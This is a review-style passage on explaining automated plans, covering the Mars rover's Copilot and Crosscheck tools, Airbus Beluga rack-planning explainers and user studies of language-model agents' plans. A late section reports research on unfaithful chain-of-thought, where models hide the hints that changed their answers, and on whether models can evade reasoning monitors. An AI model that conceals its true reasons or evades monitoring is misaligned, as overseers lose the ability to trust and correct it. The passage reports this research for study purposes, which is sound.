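Each constraint on its own allows the photograph at some time, so Crosscheck then checks them in pairs. The start time and mast constraints both allow it between 10:00 and 11:50, and the brushing and mast constraints both allow it between 12:00 and 13:00. The start time and brushing constraints have no time in common, so Crosscheck reports these two as the reason.

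If every pair were compatible, it would check sets of three. Three constraints that are compatible in pairs can clash only if at least one of them allows several separate periods. Suppose the mast is free from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 13:00 to 14:00, the light is good from 9:00 to 12:00, and the photograph must come after the brushing, which ends at 11:00. Any two of these constraints leave time for the photograph, but all three together leave none. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues have not needed sets larger than three. The result has the same form as a goal conflict in the family's afternoon, except that it consists of constraints on one activity.

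Crosscheck shows which constraints the staff could relax but does not suggest new values for them, and the staff need domain expertise to choose. They could allow the photograph to start at noon, if the light is still good enough. They could end the soil measurement half an hour earlier, so that the brushing is finished by 11:30. Dropping the rule about brushing would also resolve the clash, but then the photograph would show dust. If an activity requires a stowed drill and nothing earlier in the plan stows it, the staff can instead add an activity that does.

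A change may also reveal another obstacle. Even when all these constraints allow a common time, Copilot must also keep the battery above its minimum charge and total power below its maximum, make each nap long enough, and run the heaters only at permitted hours. Crosscheck lists each of these limits that ruled out a time Copilot tried.

A low battery is harder to explain than a clash over the arm, because many activities may have drained it. The staff can click on any moment in the schedule to see what has used energy up to then, largest amounts first. In a screen that Agrawal and colleagues reproduce, heating the wheels and the arm accounts for about 92 per cent of the energy listed. Copilot had added this heating itself, so anyone who checked only the activities the scientists had requested would have missed the main cause. The list can also be misleading, because it includes energy the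 rover used before its battery was last full, which does not affect the present charge.

### When the search order is part of the reason

Crosscheck explains why Copilot left an activity out, but a different schedule might have included it. Suppose a soil measurement can use the arm at 10:00 or at 14:00, and a drilling test can use it only at 10:00. The measurement has the higher priority, so Copilot places it first, at 10:00, and the arm is then busy when the drilling test needs it. Copilot cannot backtrack, meaning go back and change an earlier choice. A program that could would move the measurement to 14:00 and fit both. Crosscheck would report that the drilling test's start time clashes with its need for the arm, and the staff would have to notice that the measurement could move. A note from Crosscheck applies only to the order in which Copilot placed the activities, whereas a goal conflict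 holds whatever order the planner searches in.

Fox and colleagues advise against answering users' questions by describing the planner's search. That is good advice when the search makes no difference to which plans are possible or best, but Copilot's users need to know the order of its search because that order partly determines the schedule. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that users need some knowledge of how Copilot works to understand everything on the screen, and that some of Crosscheck's terms were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. They expected new users to need in-depth training.

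### The scheduler on board

Copilot is meant to prepare the staff for working with the rover's own scheduler, the Onboard Planner, so it doesn't backtrack, just as the Onboard Planner doesn't. Rovers have traditionally started each activity at a fixed time, with a generous allowance for delays. Agrawal and colleagues report that activities on the previous rover mission took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted, and a rover that finishes early wastes energy if it stays awake until the next activity. The Onboard Planner adjusts the schedule during the day so that the rover can start the next activity sooner or go to sleep.

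The rover has very little computing power for planning. Its processor runs about 133 million instructions a second, and a modern phone is 50 times as fast, according to *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, a talk by Reich and Chien (2025) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Onboard Planner also shares the processor with software that keeps the rover safe. The planner makes a single pass without backtracking, which keeps each run below an estimated 30 seconds, or 60 on the most cautious estimate.

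An activity's position in the order can therefore determine whether it happens, and Reich and Chien say the ground team needs to be aware of this order on particular sols, or Martian days. The team also has to expect the schedule to change. The rover reschedules when it wakes up, when an activity fails or ends well before or after its scheduled time, and when a timer runs out. On Mars it has rescheduled between 5 and 55 times per sol, averaging about 16. A photograph could be in the morning's schedule but missing from the one at noon, so an explanation that the staff read before sending the plan may no longer apply.

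To prepare for this, the mission's engineers built a simulation that runs a plan many times with different outcomes. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a way to see how a plan may unfold and to set the priorities, although it was still a prototype in April 2022. Explaining a plan after the event is easier. The rover sends back a summary of its schedule, and according to Reich and Chien, engineers can rerun the scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight and follow every step it took.

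The Onboard Planner went into operation on 5 October 2023, and Reich and Chien described it as an operational system in February 2025. It has two phases. In the first, the rover carries out its activities mostly in a set sequence and saves energy for later sols by going to sleep when it finishes early. In the second, the rover can reorder activities, so the order of the search should matter more.

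### Crosscheck in daily use

Crosscheck is one of the few explanation tools in this field that people have used in their everyday work, though for a smaller job than the 2020 paper describes. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021), in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, report that Copilot supported daily operations from soon after the landing by scheduling the rover's heating, waking and sleeping in plans that already had times for the other activities. A year later, Gaines and colleagues wrote that Crosscheck was helping the ground team understand Copilot's schedules and the constraints on activities that people had scheduled by hand.

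The evidence that Crosscheck improved the team's work is much weaker. While developing it, Agrawal and colleagues held weekly sessions in which its intended users made plans and diagnosed the failures. They report that the feedback was positive and that in most cases users could tell what to change just by reading the notes on the failed activity. But they don't report how many people took part, how often a diagnosis was wrong or how long it took, and they had no group that worked without the notes. The tool may well have saved a lot of time, since trying out changes one after another is slow, but nobody measured this. A small test would have been enough to measure it, for example by giving staff plans with known faults, withholding the notes for half of the plans and timing each repair.

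### Racks with two open ends

Airbus builds its aircraft from parts made at different sites and flies the large parts between sites in cargo planes called Belugas. The parts travel on frames called jigs. At the receiving site, workers unload the jigs in a fixed order, and trailers take them to a set of racks. One end of each rack faces the Beluga and the other faces the factory. When a production line needs a part, a trailer fetches its jig from the factory end. The empty jig later goes back through the racks and leaves on another Beluga.

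Only the jigs at the two ends of a rack can be taken out. If a rack holds three jigs and the factory needs the middle one, another jig may have to come out first and go back into a rack afterwards. Gnad, Hecher and colleagues call this a swap in *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (2025). Each swap adds two actions to the plan and is expensive to carry out.

The engineers also like to keep one rack empty in case the flight schedule changes, put small jigs in small racks, and store empty jigs at the aircraft end. Gnad and colleagues consider it infeasible to include all such requirements in the planning model. An engineer who objects to a plan may therefore know something that is missing from the model. The method that explained the Mars rover's detour could not represent such a user.

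### The six questions of the Beluga challenge

Airbus organised the 2025 Beluga AI Challenge with TUPLES, an EU research project on trustworthy planning and scheduling. TUPLES's *The Beluga™ Airbus Competition Challenge* (2025) announced two tracks for finding plans and one for explaining them, with a prize budget of 5,000 euros. In the explainability track, a program received a finished plan and a question about it. Gnad and colleagues list six types of question:

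1. Why is this jig on rack A instead of rack B?
2. Why load one jig on rack D instead of another jig on rack A?
3. Why not load those two jigs in the opposite order?
4. How can we reduce the number of swaps?
5. What happens if we close rack A for maintenance?
6. How can we keep one rack empty all the time?

The first three questions each include a foil. The other three are about improving the plan or coping with a change. Nearly all the questions in Krarup and colleagues' study were "why" questions, but the people who asked them weren't running a site. The challenge's list doesn't show how often engineers ask each kind of question, so it can't be compared directly with the study. Still, a system that answers only "why this and not that?" would not answer half of the questions that the organisers considered relevant to the job.

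A good answer had to establish whether the alternative was feasible, describe its consequences, and compare it with the original plan. The announcement also states the general aim that planning staff should be able to interpret and trust the solutions. Neither the announcement nor Gnad and colleagues' paper gives the organisers' scoring criteria, so the competition's result is weak evidence about how well engineers understood the answers.

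### The winning entry

A team from Linköping University in Sweden, led by Daniel Gnad, won the explainability track. The team's paper is *Explainable Planning via Counterfactual Task Analysis for the Beluga Challenge and Beyond* (Gestrin, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025). According to a May 2025 news item by WASP, a Swedish research programme, the system generates counterfactual versions of the task, uses the results to find concise logical expressions, and has a language model turn these into explanations for engineers without an AI background.

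An invented example with three racks shows how these steps can answer the question about maintenance. The program plans the day's work with every combination of open racks:

| Open racks | Is there a plan? |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | yes |
| A and B | yes |
| B and C | yes |
| A and C | yes |
| B only | yes |
| A only | no |
| C only | no |
| none | no |

The eight results reduce to one expression, B ∨ (A ∧ C), so the site needs either rack B or both A and C. A language model could translate this for the engineer as "You can close rack A as long as rack B stays open," so she doesn't have to read the table or the formula. This is more useful than a single new plan without rack A, because she also learns not to close B on the same day.

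Each step depends on the one before it. The expression can include only the factors that the counterfactual versions vary, so a program that varied only the racks would never discover that the bottleneck was a shortage of trailers. The number of versions doubles with every rack, so a larger site needs a way to choose which ones to test. "No plan" also has to mean that no plan exists, not that the planner ran out of time. Finally, the language model can leave out a condition. "You can close rack A" is true in the example, but an engineer who reads only this might close rack B as well. Gnad called the approach practical and computationally efficient, but WASP's item contains no figures on how often the explanations were correct or how well engineers understood them.

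### Exploring plans without listing them

Gnad also worked with another group on PlanPilot, a tool that answers the six questions in a different way. A task usually has far too many plans to read, so PlanPilot lets the user narrow them down. Suppose there are only three: unload a wing and then a flap; unload the wing, load an aileron and then load another wing; or unload the wing, load the aileron and then load a wing tip. All three begin with unloading the wing, so the user has no choice about that action. Loading the wing tip is a facet, an action that occurs in some plans but not in all. If the user forbids it, two plans remain. If the user then forbids loading the other wing, only the plan with the flap remains.

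When an engineer asks why a jig is on rack A instead of B, PlanPilot keeps the original plan up to the loading step and checks whether any plan can continue from there with rack B. If so, it completes one and can count the others, which shows how much room the engineer would have for later changes. If not, it can allow a longer plan, with two more actions for each extra swap the engineer will accept. A negative answer means only that no such plan exists within the permitted length.

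PlanPilot can answer the question about swaps because a single action identifies each swap. A full jig has to reach the factory, so the only reason to take it out at the aircraft end is to get at another jig. The same is true of an empty jig taken out at the factory end. PlanPilot forbids these actions one at a time. If every remaining plan contains the next action to be forbidden, no plan within the permitted length avoids swaps altogether. PlanPilot answers the question about keeping a rack empty in the same way, by forbidding every action that loads something onto that rack.

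Gnad and colleagues tested the tool on the 48 solvable problems from the explainability track. They first needed an optimal plan for each, and their planner found one within 30 minutes for 31 problems, so the results cover only those. One program could not list all the optimal plans for any of the 31 problems, and another could for only two, because some problems have millions or billions of optimal plans. There were far fewer facets than plans, and PlanPilot could list the facets for more problems than any program could list or count all the plans for.

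PlanPilot could list the facets in many more cases when part of the plan was already fixed. To imitate a user who has made some decisions, the researchers fixed a share of the steps, for example 30 per cent, to match the known plan. The slowest task was calculating how much each facet would narrow the remaining choices, because the tool has to count the facets again for every one it considers.

A list of facets can be shorter than the list of plans and still be too long for a person to use. Gnad and colleagues also demonstrate PlanPilot on a four-block puzzle that takes six moves to solve. If plans may have up to twelve moves, there are 18,697 plans and 360 facets. After the user fixes two of the moves, 25 plans and 32 facets remain, so it is quicker to read the plans. Gnad and colleagues present their paper as a "successful deployment" in a practical planning application, but the users in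 the experiment were simulated. The experiment measured whether a computer could produce the information in time, and no engineer had to make a decision with it.

### A tool for the engineers in Hamburg

The TUPLES project also built software for the people who run the racks, which Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues (2025) present in *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations*. They report that when a new flight arrives or the production schedule changes, experienced engineers currently replan by hand, which can take up to two hours in complicated situations. The prototype helps the engineers plan and interactively explains why a problem has no solution and what they would have to give up on one objective to do better on another.

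These explanations resemble the goal conflicts in the family's afternoon. *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations*, the EU's CORDIS page on the TUPLES project, describes methods of this kind. An engineer might learn, for instance, that she can't keep one rack empty, close another for maintenance and also avoid all swaps on the same day. She can then use her knowledge of the factory to decide which of the three matters least, without needing to understand the planner.

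Explanations of goal conflicts helped lay users in some of the earlier tests, but engineers who have run the racks for years may already know most of the trade-offs. If so, they would learn little from the explanations. But they may also ask harder questions and learn more from the answers.

In May 2025 the TUPLES researchers took the prototype to Airbus's production site in Hamburg for a user study with the planning engineers who work with the racks. These engineers are the right people to ask, and two hours of replanning by hand would be a natural baseline. The 10 per cent cut in manufacturing time reported on CORDIS is an Airbus estimate, made before the study, of what the project's planning methods would achieve, and does not concern explanations.

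No known measurement, from Hamburg or from the Perseverance mission, shows that operators decided better or faster with these explanations than without them.

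## Language-model agents that state their own plans and reasons

The rover's staff and the Airbus engineers ask about schedules that a program worked out from explicit constraints. Many agents now in use have no such constraints to look up. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A language-model agent passes the model's text to tools, such as a flight-booking service or a file editor, so that the model can act. When a user asks an agent to exchange money or fix a bug, the model writes a plan in ordinary sentences. If the user asks for a reason, the model writes that too.

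### Two texts and no planning model

When the onlooker asked why the robot fetched a key, a program could run her alternative through the planning model and find the missing precondition. A language model has probably learned that locked doors need keys, but that knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights. Model reconciliation needs a list of preconditions to compare with the user's beliefs, and nobody can read one from the weights. The language model can be asked to write a list, but nothing guarantees that it used that list when it planned.

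An agent's explanation can still be useful. Suppose an agent books an early flight and says that the meeting starts at noon. The user can check when the meeting starts, but not whether that was why the agent chose the flight. The agent may have chosen it because it was the first search result.

The role of an agent's stated plan or reasons depends on when the agent writes them. If the agent shows its plan before acting, the user can stop a mistake. Reasoning it writes while acting can influence what it does next. An explanation it writes afterwards may describe the action correctly, but can't have influenced it. Some systems avoid relying on any of these texts by using the language model only to translate for a formal explainer.

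Researchers used to make a more basic objection, that language models can't plan, but as a general claim about ability this is out of date. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that the models' ability to produce executable plans is "rather limited", and Fouilhé and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that models with the current architecture will never plan complex tasks reliably. But Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp claimed in 2025 that the best models rival conventional planners. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, up from a best score of about half a per cent in March. Users still have a reason to review the plan, because solving many tasks doesn't guarantee success on the next one.

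### A plausible plan for exchanging money

He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested whether such reviews work. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding four outliers and people who failed attention checks. Participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a plan with numbered main steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment.

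The researchers varied two kinds of control. About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of this, about half could check each action and correct it. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. The table compares the group with neither kind of control to the group with both. The researchers rated the assistant's original plans from 1 to 5, and the trust figures come from the group without control:

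| Task | Rating of the plan | People who trusted it | Correct result without control | Correct result with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan's first main step was to log in, and its second was to carry out the exchanges, with the purchase and the sale as sub-steps. The sub-steps were in the right order and had the right amounts, but the assistant performed only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

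Splitting the second step in two would have fixed the plan. Participants had learned the rule in a tutorial, but few applied it. Of those who could edit the plan, 10 to 13 per cent got both transactions done, and none of the other participants did. Domain expertise would not have helped much, since a currency trader would find nothing wrong with the transactions. The user had to know how the assistant turned text into actions, which is closer to planning expertise.

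Editing also made good plans worse. The alarm plan was correct, but its average rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. People who could edit it got the right alarms significantly less often than people who couldn't. Over all six tasks, the groups' success rates ranged from 47 to 56 per cent, and neither kind of control significantly affected them. People who took part in planning reported more mental demand, more frustration and less confidence in the plans. One participant found planning challenging and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

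Checking the assistant's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check its actions got the right result in 22 to 23 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for the others. Most people who could check still missed the mistake or failed to correct it.

### Did people trust the wrong plans?

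In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant said yes to a plan rated 5 or no to one rated lower. By this measure, trust was calibrated about half the time in every group, and being able to edit the plan made no significant difference overall.

Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also have been right half the time. People in the group without control came close to doing this, trusting 86 per cent of the flawed plans and 87 per cent of the sound ones. He and colleagues report a strong correlation between a plan's rating and calibrated trust (r = .72), but that follows almost automatically if people trust nearly every plan. The correlation between the rating and trust itself was only .06.

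The ratings are an imperfect standard, though. The credit-card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, so anyone who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. Yet the assistant got the right result 78 per cent of the time without any user involvement, which seems inconsistent with the paper's appendix, according to which the assistant can't complete the task correctly without that step. Trusting the plan for Japan counted as calibrated, although the trip nearly always went wrong. The currency task gives the clearest evidence, because the plan was flawed, its execution always failed unless someone repaired it, and most people trusted the plan.

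Participants' experience with language models was unrelated to how well they judged the plans (r = .05, p = .40). Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the results of execution (r = −.20, p = .002). A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the success rates are dated, but people may not have become better at spotting a well-written plan that won't work.

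### Making people examine the plan

Plan review might work better if users had to think about the plan before accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake that carried over into the draft: one had a wrong step, one lacked a step and one included irrelevant steps.

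Participants first looked at the plan and draft. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the mistake.

People who considered assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered "what if" accepted it most often (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither group differed significantly from the control group. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduced overreliance therefore rests on a comparison with another intervention, which may itself have increased overreliance. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

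A second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, reverses the result. The assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). In this analysis, participants were also more accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted figures. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, but Ghosh and colleagues don't explain them. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for either question.

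Those participants reviewed fixed texts and had no agent to run. The most relevant 2026 study of a working system is *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by He, Kim and colleagues. Their prototype, AMBIPOM, uses a language model to divide a task among four agents that specialise in code, mathematics, search and common sense. It draws the plan as boxes for subtasks, joined by arrows that show which results each subtask needs. A user can run one subtask and inspect its output before running the rest. With a tool like this, someone exchanging currency could have run the second step alone and noticed that only one transaction took place.

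AMBIPOM's users can edit the diagram directly or tell the planner in words what to change. If they select part of the plan, the language model receives only that part and a description of its inputs and outputs. This protects the rest of the plan from unwanted changes. But the model may miss a requirement that appears only elsewhere in the plan, and the user has to notice the omission.

Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory tried both AMBIPOM and a simpler version. They mixed direct edits with written instructions, trading off effort, control and risk. All of them used language models at least daily, and they were unusually wary. On seven-point scales, they rated their trust in the models' answers at 3.6 on average and their habit of verifying them at 5.3. The study illustrates how such people steer a plan, but it is too small, and its participants too experienced, to show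 whether ordinary users would catch a plausible mistake.

### What a user approves when she approves a plan

Software developers already review agents' plans at work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plan with seven sections: the goal, context, files to modify, new files, steps, criteria for verifying the work, and risks. The developer approves the plan or sends it back with comments. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often contained implementation steps, file locations and testing instructions.

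These describe what the agent will do. None of the seven sections is reserved for why it chose this approach over another, so a developer who would have done something else has to ask. The agent can then write a contrastive explanation, but she has no planning model to check it against. For code, she can at least try her alternative and run the tests.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that several developers treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, and judged the work by how good the plan looked instead of reading all the code. This saves a lot of effort if the agent keeps to the plan, but in the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, about a third of the plans rated 5 still led to a wrong result. In nearly half of those cases, the assistant chose the right kinds of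 action but got a detail wrong, such as a date. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

*The Default Trap* (2026) measured more directly how far a written plan steers an agent. Across 1,080 runs, agents using various language models worked either without a plan or with one of two plans that set different priorities. In the retail and airline tasks, the plans shifted which information the agents looked up first by 82 to 100 points on a 100-point measure. Success rates in these tasks changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero, so an agent that begins as planned can evidently still go wrong later. Outside these tasks, one model's success rate fell from 100 per cent without a plan to 86 per cent with one plan and 81 per cent with the other.

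### Does the written reasoning explain the behaviour?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not be a faithful account of the model's reasons, although people naturally read it as one.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by changing something that affects its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no acknowledgement of the hint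 that had changed it.

Kambhampati, whose group developed model reconciliation, objects to calling the intermediate text a model produces "reasoning". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that this text can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't require the steps to form a valid argument.

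Stechly, Valmeekam and others in the group support this with an experiment, *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained models to solve mazes by writing first the steps of a standard search algorithm and then the route. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program could check every step. Models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and still found the right route. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes performed about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar types of maze.

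The experiment shows that intermediate text can be useful without being a meaningful account of the solution. However, the models were small and trained from scratch on a formal notation. A large model that has learned from human writing may make more use of what its sentences mean, so the result doesn't show that its reasoning is meaningless.

Some researchers have replied to the sceptics by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) separates text that rationalises an answer from text the model needs to compute it. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it. But if a task requires several intermediate results that the model can't work out without writing them down, those results are much more likely to appear in the text. METR, an organisation that evaluates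 AI systems, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), after testing hints that took more work to use.

An agent's written reasoning is useful, but it isn't a complete explanation. An agent may have to write down the prices of three flights to compare them, yet leave out that it favoured one airline from the start. Written reasoning is better evidence of what a model has worked out than of what it has ignored or preferred without saying so. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

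Users must also be able to read the text in time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed and interviewed software practitioners about how they supervise agents. About half of the survey respondents set limits in advance, and 31 per cent reviewed changes step by step. The interviews suggest that displayed reasoning helps only when people can keep up with it and make sense of it. The displayed reasoning may also not be the model's full chain of thought.

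### Predicting a model's answers

An unfaithful explanation could still help someone predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They showed a judge a question and a model's answer, then asked the judge to predict the model's answer to an altered question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" instead of "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" The judge made these predictions without an explanation in one phase and with the model's own explanation in another.

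Some judges were language models. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. Explanations also made human judges more accurate at predicting GPT-4's answers to variations of 50 questions.

Part of the language-model judges' improvement with explanations may come from guessing more often, not from guessing better. On questions with added context, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, which is worse than tossing a coin. Hong and Roth also report how often the judges guessed, so the overall figure probably counts no guess as a failure.

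Explanations that the model wrote after answering helped the judges about as much as the step-by-step reasoning it wrote before answering. This fits the idea that an explanation can be informative without being the process that produced the answer. If a model's explanation is that Aristotle died long before laptops existed, a reader can guess how it will answer the same question about smartphones, whatever led to its first answer.

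The study concerns single answers, not plans. To predict a plan, a user has to anticipate a series of choices, each of which affects the next. Even if she predicted each choice correctly nine times out of ten, and her mistakes were independent, she would get all of a ten-step plan right only about 35 per cent of the time. The study also doesn't test whether users could tell that a plan would fail.

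### Looking back at a finished run

An explanation given afterwards can draw on a record of which tools the agent used and what information passed between them, instead of the model's own account. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared presenting a finished run as a chat with presenting it as a workflow diagram. In one task, the agent had to add new reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the reviews already there but didn't use them to filter out repeats. This was hard to detect from the final spreadsheet, but the workflow diagram showed that nothing connected the reading step to the writing step.

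A diagram can't show every kind of mistake. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. The steps may look normal in such a case, so the user has to know or look up that the place doesn't exist. Even when the diagram shows a missing connection, it doesn't show why the agent left it out. It describes the run, which may be enough to repair the mistake.

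Better interfaces can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve people looked for mistakes in the recorded actions of an agent that operates a computer. They found mistakes faster with a new interface, but those who missed a mistake with it were more confident that the agent had been right than those who missed one with the old interface. A clearer record is still worth having, but users who find no mistakes in it may be too quick to conclude that the agent made none.

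### A separate explainer for each part of a robot

A robot may combine a language model with software for navigation, speech and other functions, so no single planning model covers everything it does. A user who asks why the robot didn't go to the kitchen rarely knows which part was responsible. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each part its own explainer and uses a selector to choose among them.

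They built HEXAR for a home-assistance robot with five modules:

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| task planner | a language model reads the request, the plan, any errors and the status of each step |
| navigation | a language model reads filtered navigation logs |
| asking a person for help | a causal model finds what would have changed the outcome |
| speech | a template reports that an utterance took too long |
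| pizza recommendations | a feature-ranking method finds the most influential ingredient |

The selector first checks the latest plan. If a step failed, it chooses the explainer for the module responsible for that step. If the plan itself was invalid, it chooses the planner's explainer. If it finds neither problem, a language model chooses an explainer based on the user's question. The selector also gives the explainer the task to explain and the time it took place.

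Love and colleagues tested HEXAR on 180 combinations of situations and questions. They compared it with a single language model that explained the whole robot and with a system that combined the answers of all the explainers. HEXAR was significantly better at naming the true cause and leaving out false information, and it was faster. They scored the explanations against known causes, which is a stricter test than asking people whether they liked the explanations, but it doesn't show whether users understood them or could act on them.

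The selector can send a question to the wrong explainer because its rule gives failures priority over what the user asked. If the robot recommends a pizza and then fails to reach the kitchen, a question about the pizza goes to the navigation explainer. This version also picks only one explainer, so its answer may be incomplete when two modules contributed to a problem. The general design allows several explainers to answer together, and a designer could change the selector's rule.

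HEXAR uses more dependable methods where a module's structure permits them. Its causal model, for instance, can calculate what would have allowed a request for help to succeed. But the robot still relies on a language model to answer "why this plan?". The language model receives the plan and the record of each step, which should prevent some mistakes, but the reason it gives is again generated text.
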